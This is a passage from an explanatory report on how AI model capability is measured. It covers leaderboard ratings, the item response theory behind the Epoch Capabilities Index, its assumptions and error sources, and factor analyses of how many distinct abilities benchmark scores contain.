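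The odds that one model beats another also depend on who votes. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that a single rating misrepresents users who want different things from a model. They propose that, for any model outside the top k, the share of users who prefer it to the top k as a group should be at most on the order of 1/k. Bradley–Terry rankings of LMArena data can violate this condition. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends a small portfolio of models instead of one global ranking.

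Only differences between ratings affect the predicted odds, so adding 100 points to every model's rating leaves the predictions unchanged. Ratings from different years are comparable only if some models link the two pools or we hold one model's rating fixed, as Artificial Analysis does with GPT-5.5 on AA-Briefcase. Even then, a rise of 100 points means better odds against the same opponents on the same kind of task. To treat it as a given amount of capability, we would have to assume that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability, and ranks were supposed to avoid that kind of assumption about comparability.

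## Estimating one ability from many benchmarks with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model but treats the tests as the opponents. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. The version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

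expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

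| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The last row equals 2.77/α for any benchmark. A shallow slope often means that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If models solved every task with difficulty below their ability and failed every task above it, the curve would show the share of tasks below each ability level. The standard deviation of task difficulty would then be 1.81/α, or about 23 ECI points for WeirdML and 9 for ARC-AGI. The true spread is smaller because real models also fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, which flattens the curve.

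A fuller version adds a floor b and a ceiling c:

expected score = b + (c − b) × σ(α × (C − D))

The curve now runs from b to c, and D is the ability at which a model reaches the midpoint between them. Subtracting b from the score and dividing by c − b gives back the simpler curve. Epoch AI therefore rescales the scores first and fits two parameters per benchmark instead of four. Solving the equation for C gives the ability that a single raw score s points to:

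C = D + (1/α) × ln((s − b)/(c − s))

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

IRT can compare two benchmarks that no model has taken together, as long as a chain of other results connects them. Suppose three tests each have a slope of 0.2. An older model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the medium one. The 88% puts it about 10 points above the easy test's difficulty, since ln(0.88/0.12)/0.2 is about 10, and the 12% puts it about 10 points below the medium test's. The medium test is therefore about 20 points harder than the easy one. A newer model scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on the hard one, so the hard test is about 10 points harder than the medium one. The newer model's ability equals the hard test's difficulty, and the older model is about 20 points below both, so it should score about 2% on the hard test.

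Errors also pass along the chain. If the older model had scored 17% on the medium test by luck, that test would appear only 18 points harder than the easy one, and the newer model and the hard test would both end up 2 points lower on the scale. Several shared models would average out such errors, which is one reason Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer benchmark results. When they relaxed this rule, most ability estimates stayed about the same, but more were implausibly high or low.

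In the example the slopes were given, but a real fit has to estimate them too. Each model adds one unknown and each benchmark adds two. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had 255 unknowns. Two of these are arbitrary, so their 1,324 scores had to determine the other 253, about five scores for each.

### The arbitrary origin and unit

Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes no prediction. The data therefore can't determine the scale's origin or unit, so the index builder has to choose both.

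Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI uses the two models themselves as anchors:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)/(C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies that the second anchor is GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. The gap of 0.84 becomes 20 points, so one unit on the older scale is about 24 ECI points. GPT-4, with an ability of 1.60, would get an ECI of 125, close to the 125.7 in Epoch AI's launch table.

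The choice of anchor benchmark made little difference to the abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated. The ECI scale is also anchored to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no error margin because every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. The score of a model far above GPT-5 depends heavily on the estimated gap between these two models. If that gap were 5% smaller on the underlying scale, Claude Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would become 25.3 points.

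### Fit quality in the 2025 paper

Ho and colleagues chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty for large parameter values. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every benchmark would have no best ability estimate, because a higher ability would always fit slightly better. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the penalty as roughly 0.1 times the mean square of all the parameters.

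The fit explained benchmark scores fairly well. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, and errors on some benchmarks followed a clear pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

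Individual errors can be much larger. In the launch data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 133.6 and scores 9% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking has an ECI of 135.4 and scores 58%. A two-point difference in a single ability can't plausibly explain that gap, so the scores probably reflect more than one ability.

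The data also provide little evidence about the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1, and the line fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). But the two shapes imply different gaps in ability near the top. On an S-curve with a slope of 0.2, going from 93% to 97% takes 4.4 points of ability, while going from 50% to 54% takes 0.8. On the straight line, both steps take the same amount. The choice between the Elo curve and the normal curve for win rates raises the same problem.

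Estimates for the hardest benchmarks are less reliable because few models had done well on them, leaving most scores on the flat bottom part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated these benchmarks' difficulty.

### Exchange rates in a fitted index

An IRT index implies exchange rates between benchmarks, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. In a least-squares fit, the effect of one more percentage point on a benchmark is proportional to the slope of its curve at the model's ability, which is α × p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted score. For a model with an ECI of 145.4, a point on ARC-AGI therefore counts as much as 2.6 points on WeirdML. At an ECI of 165, the predicted scores are 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI curve is flatter there, so a point on WeirdML counts as much as 3.4 points on ARC-AGI.

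These rates reflect how informative each score is about the fitted ability, which depends on how well the benchmark agrees with the others. In the four-model example, we can convert each rescaled score r to its logit, ln(r/(1 − r)), and fit the twelve values by least squares as slope × (ability − difficulty). With the quiz's slope set to 1, the parcel test's slope is 0.89 and document ranking's is −0.15, so doing well at document ranking would count slightly against a model. Epoch AI's current method allows only positive slopes. Under that restriction, document ranking's slope would shrink towards zero and the index would ignore the test.

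Either way, B comes first by a wide margin, although its average was only 0.008 higher than A's. Scores on the quiz and the parcel test largely agree, so the fit treats what they have in common as ability and the rest as noise. If the table contained five copies of the document-ranking test, the same calculation would put A first and B last. Three tests are too few for a serious fit, but a larger one works the same way. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field.

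### The Bayesian ECI and a continuous-response model

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. It starts from a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and uses the scores to calculate how probable each combination of values is. The ECI is the mean of the resulting distribution for a model's ability. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the ability has a 90% probability of being in that range if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The priors for ability and difficulty are flat over a wide range. The benchmarks' slopes have a common prior whose spread the fit estimates from the data, so scores on other benchmarks help estimate the slope of a benchmark with few scores. The fit does not use release dates, developers or training compute.

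The new method also assumes that noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%, whereas least squares treats an error of 5 percentage points the same way at every score level. The beta distribution in the Bayesian version has a standard deviation of 2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise level at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%. Each benchmark has its own σ_b, so results from noisy benchmarks count for less.

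Epoch AI moves scores of 0 and 1 to 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting, but these limits are arbitrary. On a curve with a slope of 0.2, a score of 0.999 corresponds to an ability 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 0.99 corresponds to 23. The rule that a model needs four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 makes extreme scores less likely to decide its ECI, though a model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. Under this rule, a new frontier model that gets above 90% on nearly everything has to wait for results on harder benchmarks before it can get an ECI.

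Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, made a different choice. He needed a measure of capability to calculate how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of quality, and fitted 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. His continuous-response model is

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + noise

where θ is ability, d is difficulty and a is the slope. The noise has the same standard deviation, 0.449, for every benchmark and at every score level. That standard deviation covers the range from 39% to 61% around an expected score of 50%, but only from 92% to 97% around 95%.

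The three kinds of noise imply different weights for high scores. The table compares the information a single score provides about ability with the information the same benchmark provides when the expected score is 50%.

| Expected score | Least squares | Beta distribution, σ_b = 10 points | Zhu's logit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1 |

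Least squares gives almost no weight to a benchmark that an AI model has nearly saturated, while Zhu's model gives it as much weight as any other. The beta distribution gives it a weight in between, which seems the most sensible because scores vary less near the ceiling but errors in the answer key matter more there.

Zhu tried a beta distribution first, but the fit had no solution. Scores on 86% of the benchmarks fall on a coarse grid, such as multiples of 1%, and several models often have the same score. The fit can then keep improving as the assumed noise shrinks. Giving each benchmark its own noise level in the logit model failed for a similar reason, because the curve can pass almost exactly through the scores of a benchmark that few models have taken. Epoch AI's prior makes extremely small noise levels very improbable, which should prevent this problem.

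Despite the differences, Zhu's ability estimates have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models. But agreement about order is weak evidence that the distances between models are right, as one of his own checks shows. His scale depends on ten anchor benchmarks that link older and newer models. He fits these first, then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed while he fits the rest. On six of the nine anchors he could test, models of equal ability but different release years had systematically different scores. This could happen if the questions were in the newer models' training data, although models from different years also differ in other ways.

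Removing those six anchors left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But when Zhu used the point estimates of ability, the estimated annual decline in prices at constant capability changed from 59% to 32%. The price estimate depends on the distances between models, which can differ considerably between two scales that rank the models in nearly the same order.

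### Wrong floors and ceilings

*A benchmark is a sensor* calculates how precisely a single score determines a model's ECI. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The curve is flatter near the top, so the same noise in the score corresponds to a wider range of abilities. The two estimates are 14.4 points apart, which implies a slope of about 0.2, since ln(0.95/0.05)/14.4 ≈ 0.20.

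At that slope, a wrong floor or ceiling can shift the ability estimate more than noise does. If a model scores 30% on four-option questions and the index builder ignores guessing, its estimated ability relative to the benchmark's difficulty is ln(0.30/0.70)/0.2 = −4.2 points. With a floor of 25%, the estimate is ln(0.05/0.70)/0.2 = −13.2, which is 9 points lower. A model that scores 93% appears to be 12.9 points above the difficulty if the ceiling is assumed to be 100%. If the true ceiling is 95%, the estimate is ln(0.93/0.02)/0.2 = 19.2, about 6 points higher.

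| Raw score | ECI points too high if a 25% floor is ignored | ECI points too low if a 95% ceiling is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 93% | 1.6 | 6.3 |

Wrong floors therefore mostly inflate the estimated ability of weak models. Overlooked errors in the answer key mostly make the estimates for strong models too low, and using a ceiling of 0.95 when the true ceiling is 1 would make them too high by the same amounts.

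The error in a model's final ECI is usually smaller, for two reasons. The table holds the benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed, but a full fit would adjust both to the uncorrected scores and absorb part of the error. The model's results on other benchmarks also dilute the error, though in a least-squares fit a wrong floor can weaken this dilution by giving the uncorrected score too much weight. A score of 30% becomes 0.067 when corrected, and should then have only about a sixteenth of the weight of a 50% score. Left uncorrected, it has about 70% of the weight of a 50% score.

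A ceiling that is too low can distort ability estimates even more. With a ceiling of 0.70, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, rescaled to 1.15. Clipping that to 0.999 would imply an ability 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty at a slope of 0.2. With a ceiling of 0.85, the same score would imply an ability 14 points above it. Anyone building an index that includes such a benchmark should at least report how much the results change between the two ceilings.

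### Benchmark scores and question-level data

Standard IRT uses the result of every question. Ho and colleagues instead used each benchmark's overall score, because they wanted to include a wide range of tasks and difficulties and question-level results are not available for many benchmarks. The index therefore depends on how tasks are grouped into benchmarks. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, contributes one score, the same as a benchmark with 50 tasks.

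As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. Suppose two benchmarks have equal slopes, and a model's results point to an ability of 150 on one and 156 on the other. The fit puts the model at about 153. If someone splits the second benchmark in two, the estimate rises to about 154, although the model has answered no new questions. The Bayesian version gives each benchmark its own noise level, but this doesn't solve the problem. A model that is unusually good at one half will probably be unusually good at the other, yet the fit treats the two high scores as independent evidence. Adding a benchmark's successor to the index has a similar effect, as with ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 in Zhu's data.

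Question-level data would largely remove the dependence on how questions are grouped into benchmarks, since each question would count once. It would also allow a separate guessing rate for each question. The estimated abilities might change noticeably. When Zhu fitted a standard IRT model to the individual questions of five benchmarks, the median rank correlation with the abilities from his main scale was 0.73, and for chess puzzles it was only 0.10.

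The low figure for chess mostly reflects the benchmark itself rather than the use of question-level data, since even overall accuracy on the puzzles had a correlation of only 0.21 with ability on the main scale. The samples were also small, with 10 to 30 models per benchmark. The comparison suggests a single benchmark is a poor substitute for the whole index, but it can't show whether a question-level index covering all the benchmarks would differ much from the ECI.

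### Missing and selected scores

IRT estimates a model's ability from the scores that exist, without counting missing ones as zero. This works well if scores aren't missing because the model would have done better or worse than IRT predicts. Testing weak models on easy benchmarks and strong models on hard ones is therefore harmless, because the fit accounts for difficulty, but leaving out disappointing results can make the ability estimate too high.

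Suppose a model has an ability of 150 and takes six benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. It should average 50%, but it is better at some subjects than others and scores 62, 57, 52, 48, 43 and 38%. All six results together give the correct estimate of 150. If the developer publishes only the best four, the average rises to about 55% and the estimated ability to about 151. That increase is about half the two-point ECI gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Lee's comparison.

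In Zhu's table, which draws on Epoch AI's collection, 26% of the scores come from the models' own developers. The share is 40% on the ten anchor benchmarks, which link older models to newer ones on the scale, and 19% on the others, so selective reporting could do the most harm to those links. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results. It also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. These sources reduce the bias but can't remove it from older benchmarks that depend on developers' reports.

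Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such bias in 19 recent benchmarks. Nine had at least one score published by a major developer, and the other ten had none. Abilities estimated from the first group were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of a similar size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference is not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real bias of a few points. It also can't detect whether a developer reports a benchmark for one model and omits it for the next.

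### Old scores that move

Because the fit estimates abilities and difficulties together, a new result can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the estimated ability of every model that took the benchmark. Epoch AI says that a model's ECI may shift slightly even if its own data stay the same, and that the anchor values may change in future. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 older results to their data, GPT-5 fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62, shrinking the gap between them by 6%.

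Published ECI values have also changed. Lee's comparison gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, while *The Epoch Brief* gave it 169 when Fable 5.2 came out. New results for Astra may explain part of the change. The three-point difference is larger than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in Lee's comparison, so combining values from different editions of the index could reverse the order of two models.

An index builder can prevent this by freezing the difficulties and slopes and estimating only the abilities of new models. Epoch AI does this for the mathematics and software versions of the ECI, which take their benchmark parameters from the general index. Freezing keeps old values stable but also preserves any errors in the frozen parameters. If a new benchmark's difficulty is estimated too high because few models have done well on it, the index will overrate every later model tested on it.

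### Two theories of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that plain accuracy and IRT assume different theories of capability. Plain accuracy corresponds to classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Every question counts equally, and capability means the average result on that set of questions. In IRT, capability is an unobserved trait that explains the pattern of right and wrong answers, and some questions reveal more about it than others.

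Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have different abilities. Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.1 and the other 0.3. One model answers only the steeper question correctly, and another answers only the shallower one. Both have 50% accuracy, but the first model's most likely ability is 154.5 and the second's is 145.5. Someone who cares only about these two questions has no reason to prefer the first model, but its higher ability is a reason to expect better results on other questions, provided that the fitted slopes carry over to them.

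Both theories treat errors as random, and Jo and Wilson doubt that this holds for AI. A model's answers can change systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings or the surrounding context. Adding more questions in the same format won't average out these errors, and they may appear as differences in ability in an IRT fit.

They also describe cognitive diagnostic models, which replace the single ability with a list of separate skills. In one version, an AI model answers a question correctly if it has every skill the question requires and incorrectly otherwise, apart from lucky guesses and careless slips. Strength in one skill then can't make up for the absence of another, whereas in the ECI a very good result on one benchmark can offset a poor result elsewhere. Jo and Wilson do not think any one theory is best for every purpose, and they ask evaluators to state which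 one they are using. The ECI's theory is that a single number can predict a model's score on every benchmark, and evaluators can test this against the scores.

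## How many abilities the scores contain

If a single ability underlies all the benchmarks in the ECI, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and the scores should show no further pattern once we account for that ability. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for intelligence tests, and a related method, principal component analysis. Both start from the correlations between tests.

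### An example with two subjects

Suppose a large number of models take two mathematics tests and two coding tests, with these correlations:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. We first rescale every test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. We also require the squares of the weights to add up to 1. The first component is then half the sum of the four scores, and its variance of 3 is 75% of the total. The second component is half the difference between the sum of the mathematics scores and the sum of the coding scores, and its variance of 0.6 is 15% of the total. The last two components are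 differences between tests of the same subject, and explain 5% each.

Here, "explains" means that someone who knew only a model's first component could reconstruct its four scores with a quarter of the squared error they would get by always guessing each test's average. This doesn't show that three quarters of what the models can do is general, or that a common cause makes the scores rise together. The first component would explain 25% even if the four tests were unrelated.

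Factor analysis treats each score as a loading times an unobserved factor, plus a part specific to that test. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. In the example, the best-fitting loading is 0.82 for every test, which implies a correlation of 0.67 for all six pairs. The actual correlations are higher than this between tests of the same subject and lower between tests of different subjects. The factor accounts for 0.82², or 67%, of the variance. The first principal component accounts for more because it also includes some variation specific to individual tests.

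At least two other descriptions reproduce the correlations exactly. One has a mathematics ability and a coding ability, which correlate at 0.75 and each have loadings of 0.89 on their own tests. The other, called a bifactor model, has a general ability with a loading of 0.77 on all four tests, plus unrelated mathematics and coding abilities with loadings of 0.45 on their own tests. Its general ability accounts for 60% of the total variance and 75% of the common variance, which is the part that tests share. More data on the same four tests couldn't show which description is right.

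Analysts usually choose the number of factors with Kaiser's rule or parallel analysis. Kaiser's rule keeps the components with a variance above 1, the variance of a single test. Parallel analysis keeps those with more variance than the corresponding components of random data of the same size. Both methods keep only one component in the example, because the second has a variance of just 0.6.

Fit statistics compare the correlations that a factor model implies with the observed correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and values above 0.10 are conventionally considered poor. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no tests correlate, and should be at least 0.90 or 0.95. In a large sample, the single factor in the example would have an RMSEA of about 0.47 and a CFI of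 about 0.84, so an analyst would reject it. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis depend on the size of the second dimension, so they can miss one that is real but small. Fit statistics can detect it because they test whether one factor can reproduce the correlations.

### Reflective and formative indices

Psychologists call an index reflective if it treats the scores as effects of an underlying ability, and formative if its components define the quantity it measures. The Human Development Index is formative, since it defines development as a combination of life expectancy, schooling and income. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is also easiest to defend as formative, as a summary of work that its builders consider important. The ECI's equation is reflective because it uses a single ability to predict every score, and Epoch AI describes the index as designed to capture a single capability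 factor.

Formative and reflective indexes need different evidence. The builder of a formative index has to justify the list of components and their weights. The components needn't correlate, and one that ranks models differently from the rest may be the most useful to include. A reflective index needs tests whose scores correlate across models, but not among models of equal ability. Replacing one test with another should also leave the estimated abilities about the same. The best evidence would come from an experiment. If developers trained a model further on mathematics alone and its coding also improved, that would suggest the two have a common cause.

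Correlations alone can't show the direction of causation. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, pair each of three common ways of scoring a leaderboard with a factor model that differs from it only in the direction of causation. Burnham (2025), in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

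The ECI would be a reasonable summary whether or not the pattern behind it is contingent. If it is contingent, the pattern would last only as long as developers kept investing in everything at once.

### Evidence for one dominant factor

In an influential early analysis of this kind, Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks, as Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The first principal component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three explained 96.7%. Ruan and colleagues then used the three components to predict stronger models' results on complex tasks from those of weaker models. These predictions were more accurate than ones based on training compute or the number of parameters.

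Larger samples gave similar results. Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance and had a loading above 0.76 on every benchmark.

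Epoch AI's own data support the same conclusion. Across 17 benchmarks, the median pairwise rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One paragraph of Epoch AI's methods reverses these last two figures, but its main text says correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them, so the within-category figure must be the higher one.

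The benchmarks also had a median correlation of 0.90 with the ECI, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. The median is high partly because the benchmarks are inputs to the index. If every pair of 17 tests had a correlation of 0.73, each test would have a correlation of 0.86 with the plain average of all 17. The median of 0.90 therefore adds little to the evidence from the pairwise correlations, which are themselves uncertain because some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common.

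### What one factor leaves out

Other studies have found more factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in the results of 29 models, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Maimon and colleagues found eight in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the total variance explained. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, because factors can describe the structure of intelligence only if the tests cover most of its relevant aspects. Psychologists spent decades assembling such a set of tests for humans.

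In Burnham's analysis of the ECI's data, which include tests of vision and computer use as well as the usual question-answering, the first principal component explained only about half of the variance. A second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and to FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). Burnham called this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

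Burnham interprets the component as a result of Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic's models became exceptional at coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is weak because the component is small and many scores were missing. Burnham estimated the missing scores from models with similar results, which may have strengthened patterns already in the data.

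Hardy and colleagues used over 4,000 language models' answers to individual questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They compared six factor models, each describing a different way abilities could be related across the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The last column of the table shows how well each factor model predicted held-out answers, measured by AUC.

| Factor model | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC on held-out answers |
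|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through six specific ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible factor model had the best RMSEA but predicted poorly, which suggests that it fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model, which did well on both measures. The general ability predicts answers fairly well by itself, but it doesn't account for everything in the scores. The benchmarks' labels don't fully describe the rest, because flexible factor models still fitted well after Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions between benchmarks.

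The specific abilities matter most at the top of the ranking. When models were ranked by general ability instead of leaderboard score, the two orders had a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group. Part of the change in order comes from removing other influences on the scores, such as differences between the people who submitted the models.

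Hardy and colleagues also found a possible conflict between abilities. Models tuned to follow instructions had a much higher specific ability on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but a lower one on MuSR, which tests reasoning. A single ability can't rise and fall at the same time, so this pattern is harder to reconcile with the deep world than a second factor that merely differs from the first would be. But they compared existing models that also differed in other ways, and the estimate for MuSR varied a good deal between samples.

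The number of factors can also depend on the curve that converts ability into scores. Kearns analysed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language problems. With ordinary scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. When he converted the scores to logits, which assumes an S-shaped curve, and added model size as a predictor, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. He attributes the improvement to separating size from ability, but the logit conversion seems to explain most of it, since the logits gave nearly the same split without model size (41% and 37%).

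### Safety tests and human test-takers

Safety tests, by contrast, don't produce a dominant factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate ability for each of eight safety benchmarks and analysed the correlations between these abilities across 134 models.

| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 (poor) |
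| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88 (below the usual threshold) |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97 (good) |

The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Scores on two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more do better on the first two tests and worse on the third. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

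An average of the eight benchmarks would therefore have no clear meaning. Five of them test the refusal of harmful requests, so a developer could raise a model's average by making it refuse more of everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total. They can't cleanly decide between two and three factors, but one factor clearly doesn't fit. The same methods can thus detect several dimensions when they are large. This makes the dominant factor in capability scores more informative, because factor analysis doesn't produce one automatically.

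A single scale also fails when people are added to the data. Most people do almost perfectly on the puzzles in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single ability can put humans above the models on one test and below them on the other. Whether one number is enough therefore depends on which test-takers are included.

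The four-axis version of the ECI deals with this by giving every model and every human group four abilities. It uses multidimensional item response theory, in which the expected score on a benchmark is

g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the guessing rate, θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities, d is the difficulty, and each loading a is a positive number that sets how much the benchmark depends on that ability. Because the abilities add up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The four fitted abilities correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Frontier models are above every human group on scientific knowledge, but human experts still lead on abstract puzzles.

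The data alone couldn't determine these axes. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the fit gave different results. The builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and that a new release is probably better than its predecessor. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes, although four placed the human groups differently. When the fit used three axes, the runs still gave different results.

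The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did, and the difference was about 30 times its standard error. That comparison included the human groups, so it doesn't show how much four axes would help with AI models alone.

### Progress as the common cause

Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so test scores could correlate across several years of releases without any common ability. Suppose that the typical difference between generations is twice as large as the typical difference within one, and that scores on different tests are uncorrelated within a generation. The variance between generations is then four times the variance within them, so any two tests have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 across all models. The first principal component of twelve such tests would explain 82% of the variance, although no common ability separates models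 of the same generation.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found something close to this in real data. Across 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings, and 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the first principal component explained 79% of the variance. High correlations and a large first component are therefore not enough to establish a common ability.

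The range of model release dates affects how closely benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which would rank in roughly the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other tests. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* makes the same point about FrontierMath, on which current models' scores differ.

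Several researchers have tried to remove the effects of model size or date. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general ability and the number of parameters. Kearns predicted each BIG-Bench Hard score from model size and then correlated the prediction errors. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for some pairs of tasks became slightly negative. So a model that does better than others of its size on one task still tends to do better on other tasks, but less consistently.

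The number of parameters is secret for many frontier models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When he removed the part of every score that release date could predict, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Parallel analysis still supported only one factor.

The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. With one configuration per model, the fall was 24 points instead of 15. For 58 models with known training compute, removing the effect of date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap because later models tend to use more compute.

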